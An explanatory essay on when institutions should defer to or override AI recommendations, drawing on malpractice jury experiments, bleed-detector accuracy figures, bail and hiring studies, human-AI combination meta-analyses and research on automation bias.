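# When institutions defer to AI recommendations, and when refusing them becomes irresponsible

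## Recommendations, decisions and overrides

Hospitals, insurers, public agencies, grid operators and law firms use software to suggest which scan shows a bleed, which patient should receive a donated kidney, how much each power station should generate, or how a clause should read. In most of these settings, a member of staff makes the final decision. Research in medicine, psychology, engineering, law and philosophy examines how staff make these decisions and who is responsible for the result when the person and the software disagree.

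Researchers at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall universities wrote a hypothetical malpractice case for an experiment. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a CT scan of the head. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds no bleeding, so the patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes a bleed worse. The radiologist has missed a bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

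The researchers gave this story to 282 mock jurors in two versions. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already in view. When the radiologist read it first without the flag and then again with it, 74 of 140 jurors did. The flag, the mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Only the way the radiologist read the scan differed, and this changed the share of jurors who found a failure by more than twenty percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the experiment did not explore why.

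### What counts as deferring

A recommendation is an output that proposes an action or conclusion but leaves a person formally free to decide otherwise. A decision is the act by which someone with authority settles what the institution will do, even if they only click "accept". An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, so the radiologist in the story overrode the flag.

An override concerns a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the real-time correction of one output from what it calls systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many outputs and then recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system. A hospital that switches off a poor detector changes what its staff will see in future, but it does not override an output. A radiologist who asks a colleague to look before deciding has not overridden anything either, because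 the decision has only been postponed. Postponing is often the most sensible option, but talk of "accept or override" tends to hide it.

Deference means adopting the recommendation because the system gave it, without judging the case oneself. It differs from automation bias, which means following a system's cue, or relying on the absence of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. A person can defer even when the system is right and no available evidence contradicts it.

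Deference also differs from using the output as evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a "total evidence" view, on which a user should weigh a reliable system's output together with their own reasons for a belief, rather than replace those reasons with it. The paper calls this a kind of deference too, although the narrower sense excludes it. In practice, the difference is whether other evidence could have changed the person's mind. A radiologist who weighs the flag against the images might come down on either side, whereas one who defers would have reported a bleed whatever the images showed.

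When a radiologist agrees with the system, an observer cannot tell whether the radiologist deferred to it or checked the scan. A log showing that staff accept 95% of recommendations therefore does not establish that they defer, because the system may be good and they may have checked. Having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the flag, as in the second version of the jury story, at least puts an independent judgement on record.

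People can also fail to use a system as evidence by ignoring it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to an AI bleed detector. Thirty-three said they trusted the output when it agreed with their own interpretation, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. These are reported attitudes and may not match behaviour, but a radiologist who gave the output weight only when it confirmed the first impression would learn nothing from it in the cases where it could help.

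### Levels of automation

People can have more or less freedom to decide against a recommendation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a ten-step scale for this, from no computer assistance to full computer autonomy. The table pairs each step with a simplified example.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
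|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A radiologist reads a scan without detection software |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | A program lists every patient compatible with a donated kidney, in no order |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A drafting program offers three wordings of a clause |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A detector marks a head scan as showing a bleed |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | A grid program sends new output levels to power stations once the operator confirms |
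| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | The same program sends them after two minutes unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A relay disconnects an overloaded line and sounds an alarm in the control room |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Automatic controls adjust generators every few seconds, and the operator can call up the record |
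| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own settings call for it | A drafting program corrects a text silently and marks only the changes it classes as major |
| 10 | Acts on its own and leaves the person out | An eligibility program rejects benefit applications, and no official can step in |

Recommendations in the strict sense sit around levels 4 and 5. At level 6, doing nothing counts as consent, so a person who wants to override the system must act quickly. From level 7 upwards, a person can only reverse a decision after the system has carried it out.

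The same paper distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Software that detects bleeding on a scan can do the whole analysis unaided without treating the patient. If it also moves flagged scans to the front of the radiologist's queue, it takes that action without human approval, even though its finding remains a suggestion.

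An institution can also move a system up the scale without changing the software. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), by trial attorney Rick Wagner, describes a hypothetical health insurer whose official policy calls its claim-scoring program advisory. But the adjusters have high caseloads, their managers rate them on efficiency, and flagged claims are delayed or denied unless an adjuster documents why the flag should be ignored. The program is officially at level 4 but works close to level 6, because its flags take effect unless someone intervenes. Wagner calls the first condition assistance and the second substitution.

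### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A detector can miss a real case or flag a case that is not there (a false alarm). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The person facing a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people scanned.

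*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, works through a detector of unexpected blood clots in the lungs with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity, at a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot. Multiplied up to 10,000 scans:

- 300 patients have a clot. The detector flags 282 of them and misses 18.
- 9,700 patients have none. The detector flags 5% of them anyway, which makes 485 false alarms.
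- Of the 767 flags, 485 are false, or 63%.

A detector that is right about 95% of scans can be wrong about most of the scans it flags when the condition is rare. If the base rate rises to 35% and the detector stays the same, only 9% of its flags are false. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a radiologist's guide to these tools, cites a study of more than 3,000 cancer patients in which most alerts were false. A clot detector raised 104 alerts, of which 36 were real and 68 false, and it missed one clot.

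For brain bleeds, the condition in the jury story, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, puts false alerts at around 40–50% among unselected emergency patients. Some products do better. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The best detector caught 159, missed 17 and raised 39 false alarms, so 80% of its flags were right.

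That 80% still doesn't apply when the detector and the doctor disagree, because most correct flags fall on bleeds that the doctor has also found. The doctors on call, typically residents, missed 24 bleeds, and the best detector flagged 17 of those. It also raised 39 false alarms. The doctors raised 21, and an unknown number of these were on the same scans as the detector's, so between 18 and 39 of the detector's false alarms were on scans that the doctors had called clear. The detector was therefore right between 30% and 49% of the time when it flagged a bleed and the doctor on call saw nothing. The same calculation gives 13% to 21% for disagreements with the board-certified radiologist who reread each scan within a few days.

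The doctors worked without the detector, so these figures show what happens when two independent readings disagree, not how a doctor behaves with a flag on the screen. Järlevi and colleagues also counted a scan as clear, without rechecking it, if both doctors and all three detectors had called it clear, so the figures leave out any bleeds that all five missed.

Even so, the arithmetic changes how the jury story looks. A flag that a radiologist has looked at and disagrees with may well be more likely false than true, but that doesn't necessarily mean the radiologist should dismiss it. A one-in-three chance of a bleed is ample reason to hold back a clot-dissolving drug until somebody else has looked. Whether to override depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on who is more likely to be right.

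### Four reasons to defer

In diagnosis, the reason to defer to a detector is that it may find more bleeds than the person does, and it matters little to the patient which of them found the bleed. The strength of this reason depends on who the person is. In Stockholm, the best detector caught 90% of the bleeds, the doctors on call caught 86% (a gap that could be chance), and the second readers caught 95%.

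Allocation means sharing out something scarce, such as donated organs, places in housing or the attention of child-protection staff. Software ranks the candidates by a formula or a risk score. When an institution has settled the formula in advance, staff have a reason to follow it even if it is no more accurate than their own judgment, because the same rule applies to everyone on the list and a doctor who moves one patient up moves another down. That reason is weaker when the ranking comes from a risk score that nobody outside the agency agreed to.

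Grid operators have to keep the supply of electricity equal to demand at every moment. Programs compute which power stations should run and at what output, and protective devices cut off faulty equipment before anyone in the control room could react. An operator might find a better answer than the program's if given an hour, but there isn't that much time, and even a correct answer is of little use after a blackout.

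Drafting differs from the other cases because a lawyer or official may ask a language model for a memorandum just to save an afternoon's work, without believing that the model writes better memoranda or that its text has any authority. Checking every citation and statement of fact would take up much of the time saved, so the wish to save time is also a reason not to read the draft closely.

### Rules, predictors and language models

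An "AI recommendation" can come from fixed rules or an optimiser, a trained predictor, or a language model. These systems work very differently, so reasons for trusting one kind do not apply to another.

A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, and anyone with access can read it. Colossus, a program that insurers widely adopted in the late 1990s and early 2000s, used set variables and weights to calculate settlement figures for injury claims. An optimiser, such as a program that schedules power stations, searches for the best solution to a problem that engineers have written down. Both are more likely to go wrong because of the rule itself, the input data or a constraint that nobody wrote down than because of the calculation. People may still defer to a rule they can read. Insurers described Colossus as advisory, but Wagner reports that litigation and regulatory investigations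 revealed it often anchored the settlement even when an adjuster nominally reviewed it.

Trained predictors, including the bleed detectors, learn from labelled past cases, and no one can extract a rule that explains why they flagged a particular case. Trust in them has to be based on error counts from patients like those they will be used on. Regulatory approval is a poor substitute for those counts. All three detectors in the Stockholm study had European and US clearance, but their sensitivity on the same scans ranged from 61% to 90%.

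Even the error count is hard to define for a language model, because a single output may contain forty separate claims. A false claim can read as smoothly as a true one. A good record on contract summaries is weak evidence that a particular court case the model cites exists.

### Costly, negligent, wrong

People who argue about overrides often run together whether an override is costly, whether it is negligent in law and whether it is wrong.

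The burden of overriding a recommendation is what actually happens to the person who does it, including the paperwork, the lost time, and the exposure if things go badly. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the jury experiment, describes the incentive this way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." An earlier experiment by the same group supports his claim. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when only the radiologist had missed it. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the system. But the burden can fall on good overrides as well as bad ones. Wagner's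 adjuster, for example, has to write the same justification whether the flag is sound or absurd.

Negligence is a legal finding that requires a claimant to show a duty, a breach of it, and damage caused by the breach. A professional breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the circumstances. An override is not negligent just because it proves mistaken, and a careless override that harms nobody gives no one a claim. The jury experiments are decent evidence of what a radiologist has to fear from lay people, but much weaker evidence of what a reasonable radiologist ought to do.

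Whether the override was wrong is a moral question. The answer depends on what the radiologist owed the patient, given what the radiologist knew or could have found out at the time, and neither a verdict nor a cost settles it. The moral and legal answers can differ in either direction. A radiologist who is confident there is no bleed but orders another scan purely as protection against a lawsuit is unlikely to lose in court, but, as Baird points out, the patient gets the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up. A doctor who moves a patient in the next room up a ranked list may never face a claim, because the person who lost the place will probably never find out.

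## When a system is more accurate, and when overriding it still helps

A claim that a system is more accurate than a person means little unless it specifies the cases, what counts as being right, and which people were compared. In the Stockholm study of bleed detectors, whether the best detector or the doctors on call did better depends on the measure. The detector found more bleeds but also raised more false alarms. It was right on 98.6% of all scans, and the doctors were right on 98.8%. A program that called every scan clear would have been right on 95.5% while missing every bleed.

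The outcome can be hard to observe. Doctors can reread a scan, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial. An article on bail algorithms from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis points out that courts discover only their lenient mistakes, when a released defendant misses trial, and that lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A system can also predict the recorded outcome very well when the institution should have cared about a different one.

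As for the people, a system may beat junior staff and lose to specialists, as the best Stockholm detector did at finding bleeds.

### Meehl, Grove and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing over whether experts or formulas predict better long before AI systems could detect bleeds. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on how best to combine information about a person into a prediction. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, the book made the question central to applied psychology. A clinician can weigh the information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, or somebody can put it into an equation. The equation may well include the clinician's own ratings, and it can still be more accurate than the clinician because it weighs them the same way every time.

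When Meehl wrote, there were about twenty comparisons, and he concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted 136 studies, in which the formula almost always matched or beat the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6–16%. Ties were also common, which the usual summary ("formulas beat experts") leaves out.

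Meehl also gave the standard argument for overriding. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because broken legs are so rare that there were none in the data used to build it.

The example works because the friend can check the fact, the fact almost settles the question, and the formula includes no proxy for it. Most reasons for overriding are weaker. A caseworker who feels that a family is coping better than its score suggests may be right, but the feeling could also come from something the score already includes or something that has no bearing on the outcome. Such a hunch can still feel much like knowing about a broken leg.

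### The arithmetic of disagreement

Take an invented example. A system and a person each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The system is right 95% of the time and the person 85%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. On average the answers fall out like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
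| System right | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| System wrong | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The system and the person disagree on 185 cases. Because each question has a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The system is right in about 142 of these cases and the person in about 43, or 23%. A person who overrides the system in every disagreement replaces its answers with their own, and accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

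Each correct override adds one correct answer, and each wrong override removes one. If a person overrides the system *n* times and is right in a share *p* of those cases, the number of correct answers changes by *n*(2*p* − 1), which is positive only if *p* is more than one half. Someone who is right in 23% of disagreements can therefore improve on the system only by limiting their overrides to a subset of cases in which they are right more than half the time.

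Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and two people each catch 40 of them. The first person overrides the system 60 times, so 20 of the overrides are wrong, and accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. The second overrides it 100 times, so 60 are wrong, and accuracy falls to 93%. Both could truthfully describe 40 cases in which they corrected the system. A hospital or agency that collects only those cases can't tell which person improved accuracy.

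Independent errors are a generous assumption. If the person also gets 30 of the system's 50 mistakes wrong, they disagree on only 140 cases and the person is right in 20 of them, or 14%. An override still has to be right more than half the time, but the person now starts further from that threshold and can correct at most 20 mistakes. The Stockholm figures suggest some overlap. With independent errors, the doctors on call and the best detector would have had two or three missed bleeds in common. They had seven, presumably because some bleeds are hard for anyone to see.

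Private information, meaning facts that the person has and the system doesn't, has the opposite effect. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 cases contain a broken leg, and the person gets 27 of them right while the system gets 18. Using the person's answers on those 30 and the system's on the rest raises the total from 950 correct to 959. But the person has to be able to tell which cases those are. On the other 970, the system is right 932 times and the person 823, a difference of about 11 in every hundred. If the person also overrides the system in 80 ordinary cases that they mistake for broken legs, the gain of nine disappears.

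The threshold for overriding changes when a miss and a false alarm do unequal harm. If a missed bleed does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to treat a scan as showing a bleed whenever the chance of one is above 10%. A doctor who suspects a bleed on a scan the detector cleared should override even with a 20% chance of being right. A doctor who wants to clear a scan the detector flagged should be more than 90% sure. In general, if a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, overriding a "no" requires a chance above *F*/(*F* + *M*) of being right, and overriding a "yes" requires one above *M*/(*F* + *M*). Both thresholds are one half when the harms are equal.

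These chances have to take the system's output into account. A doctor who first estimated a 20% chance of a bleed should lower that estimate after a good detector finds nothing, perhaps to below 10%.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail hearings are useful for comparing human predictions with a system's, because judges make the same kind of prediction thousands of times and the courts record much of what follows. A US judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial, based mainly on whether the defendant seems likely to miss court or be arrested for a new crime.

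*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of an algorithm trained on past cases. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of the high-risk defendants they released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were rearrested.

Kleinberg and colleagues still couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is on record, and worked out what would have happened if a stricter judge had jailed the riskiest of them first. Real strict judges hadn't done that, and seem to have drawn their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk. By the researchers' estimate, these judges could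 have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many people. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges react to noise as if it were information.

None of these judges had seen the algorithm's predictions, so the study compares unaided judgment with a formula, much as Meehl did. It therefore provides no direct evidence about overrides.

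In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who were given an algorithm's recommendations, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the US to adopt a pretrial risk score. The cases date from between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulated the paper. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which shows that the judges paid attention to the algorithm. But they also overrode it often, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

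A lenient judge will see more misconduct among released defendants than a strict one, however well either predicts. So the researchers compared the misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the judge had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. To estimate the missing outcomes, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from judges with different release rates. The results held under several other extrapolation methods and several definitions of misconduct.

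On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues tried to find out why. These judges overrode it about as often as the others, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar demographics, politics and years on the bench, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and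 became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

The researchers call this evidence on behaviour suggestive, which seems fair, but it fits the arithmetic well. The weaker judges had private information too, and they saw reasons for an exception where there were none. Neither a judge's experience nor how often they overrode the system would have shown a court who belonged to the 10%. To find out, somebody would have had to record each judge's overrides and follow up the outcomes.

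### Hiring managers and parole officers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies managers who hire low-skilled service workers. Fifteen firms introduced a job test at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. With the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did this more often ended up with worse hires on average.

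Hoffman and colleagues take this as a sign that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes. It is decent evidence against letting managers overrule the test freely, but it doesn't show that each exception was bad, because it compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few. Length of stay is also a narrow measure. A manager who sensibly chose a fast worker for one busy season might look bad on it.

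Parole officers' overrides had better results in *Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023) on overrides of recommended supervision levels. They used the random assignment of officers to parolees near the risk scores where the recommended level changes. When officers moved a parolee to a higher level than recommended, less reoffending followed. That doesn't necessarily show good prediction, because closer supervision could reduce reoffending for almost anybody. If so, an officer who raised levels at random would also get good results. To credit the officers' judgment, we would want to know whether the people they moved up benefited more than similar people they left at the recommended level.

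Some older medical research examines departures from written guidelines, which resemble a fixed-rule system. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures. They also cite a finding that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Both findings could be true if doctors spot exceptions better in their own families than in a busy clinic, but nobody seems to have tested that.

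### What 106 experiments found

The field studies each look at one kind of decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper converts the 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

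The combination of people and AI clearly outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.64), but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). A hospital that only compares doctors using a new tool with doctors working without it would see the first result but could easily miss the second. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

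Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Three of the experiments make this easier to picture, because they used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. Two of them came out as follows:

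| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people evidently kept their own answer in many cases where it was right and took the AI's in many where their own was wrong. With the hotel reviews, they took enough advice to improve greatly on their own 55% accuracy, but still overrode the AI too often or in the wrong places. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves. The experiments didn't test this directly, but the bail results are consistent with it.

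On average, neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference. Adding explanations to the screen may therefore not fix overrides, although results varied so much between experiments that some designs may well help.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they made something open-ended, such as text or an image, it seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Roughly 85% of the results came from decisions and only about 10% from creating content, so the meta-analysis is a good guide to detectors and risk scores as they stood a few years ago, but a poor guide to drafting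 with a language model.

In more than 95% of the arrangements, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, assigning some parts to the AI and others to people. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to 0.87. Most participants were also in artificial settings, some of them online workers paid by the task, with less at stake than a judge or a surgeon. Average accuracy is also not the only consideration, as Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth keeping in radiology or bail decisions if they prevent a few very serious errors, even if that means more small ones.

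### Newer systems

The search for those experiments ended in June 2023, only months after the first widely used chatbots appeared. Most of the more recent work is in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

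Two of the co-authors have a financial or professional stake in this. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations and that a few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI. A larger problem is that nearly all of the 106 experiments they rely on gave a person the final decision on every case. Poor results from that arrangement are weak evidence about a physician who steps in only for a specific reason, such as a drug allergy missing from the record.

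Even so, better systems make overriding harder to get right. If the system in the invented example improves from 95% to 99% accuracy and the person stays at 85%, they disagree on 157 cases out of 1,000, down from 185. The person is right in only eight or nine of those, down from about 43. Little has changed from the person's side, since they are as accurate as before and the system contradicts them about as often. But if they keep overriding it as often as before, nearly all of their overrides will now be wrong.

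## Automation bias and its opposite

People who override a good system too often worsen its results. They can also err by following the system when it is wrong, which psychologists began studying in pilots in the early 1990s. In a 1992 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Since some pilots made this mistake without automated advice, the automation accounts for only the 50-point difference between the groups.

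Shutting down the good engine is a commission error, because the pilot acts on a wrong cue. An omission error is a failure to act because no cue came. For example, a plane on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude, and the pilot does nothing because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) defined automation bias as errors of these two kinds that arise when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. A radiologist using a bleed detector makes a commission error by reporting a bleed because of a false flag, and an omission error by clearing a scan with a visible bleed because the detector didn't flag it.

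Omission errors may be harder to prevent. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments. In one, users found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than to reject a false alarm. This may be because a false alarm shows the user where to look.

### Saved effort and excess trust

Skitka and colleagues (2000) explained automation bias as a way of saving mental effort. Reading instruments or a patient's file takes work, and people check less when an automated cue gives them an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed the bias to people trusting a system more than its performance warrants.

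These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should do better when the contrary evidence is easy to find, but if they trust the system too much, they may follow it anyway. Skitka and colleagues found some support for each. When all the data were easy to access, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that contradicted the data. When the information took more work to obtain, that belief mattered much less than how vigilant people were.

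Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to separate weak from strong automation bias. A person with weak bias never consults the available contrary evidence, while a person with strong bias looks at it and follows the system anyway. "Weak" and "strong" describe how far the person engaged with the evidence, and weak bias can harm a patient just as much as strong bias.

Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with prescribing without decision support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

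Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested automation bias by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches improved the estimate and 38 replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one, so the experts would have done slightly better if they had never switched. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger, but not more frequent.

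Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so some pathologists may have been unsure and sensibly adopted the estimate of a usually reliable system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue, however, that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's capabilities, not its user's confidence. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but accepts the label because the system has generally been accurate.

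The loan officer is a convincing case of automation bias because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant, like the friend who knows about the professor's broken leg. The 38 harmful switches are weaker evidence, since the pathologists may have had no reason to distrust the AI beyond their own differing estimates. If disagreement alone were enough, a person who is right 85% of the time would show bias whenever they deferred to a system that is right 95% of the time, even though doing so is usually correct. "Evidence that contradicts the cue" should therefore mean evidence strong enough that a competent person who weighed it against the system's record would reject the cue.

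### Complacency, bad luck and seconds per case

Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as detecting a system's malfunctions less well when the system is automated than when it is under manual control. Complacency concerns how people monitor a system, whereas automation bias concerns what they decide. A radiologist who has stopped looking closely at unflagged scans is complacent even if the detector misses nothing that month. The omission error occurs later, when the detector fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist misses it too. Weak automation bias overlaps heavily with complacency, and Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable.

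Relying on an automated system can be reasonable even when it ends badly. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing in the cockpit does, even if the outcome is the same. An investigator therefore has to identify the contrary evidence before using the term. Researchers often apply the term less strictly. The most common measure in the 35 studies Romeo and Conti reviewed is agreement with wrong AI recommendations, which can include mistakes that a careful person would also have made.

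Workload makes the definition harder to apply. A benefits officer might have twenty seconds per application and accept the software's recommendation to reject one, even though a letter on page 14 of the file shows that the applicant qualifies. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, the officer isn't showing automation bias, although the evidence was in the file. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory by making a full effort, and they exclude evidence that workload or poor design makes unreasonably hard to reach.

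Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to list potential targets. According to reporting they cite, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. The researchers say that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting killings are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not of automation bias.

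The exclusion seems right, since even an alert benefits officer couldn't reach page 14 in twenty seconds. But it doesn't excuse every hurried reviewer, because twenty seconds would be plenty if the software displayed the letter's contents in a red box on the first screen. For cases in between, an institution could give the same reviewer similar files and ten minutes for each. If the mistakes disappear, the workload was probably causing them, but lack of time is a poor explanation if the reviewer still accepts the wrong recommendations with the evidence at hand.

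The insurance adjusters in Wagner's hypothetical are a different case. An adjuster who sees that a flag is wrong, but follows it because writing a justification would take too long, has judged correctly and complied under time pressure.

### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

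| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Romeo and Conti note that inexperienced radiologists made more commission errors, but omission errors were similar in all three groups.

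The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no real AI was involved. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems on a small scale. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. According to Romeo and Conti, these false findings affected the radiologists' diagnoses, and the most experienced readers were the most accurate and the most consistent.

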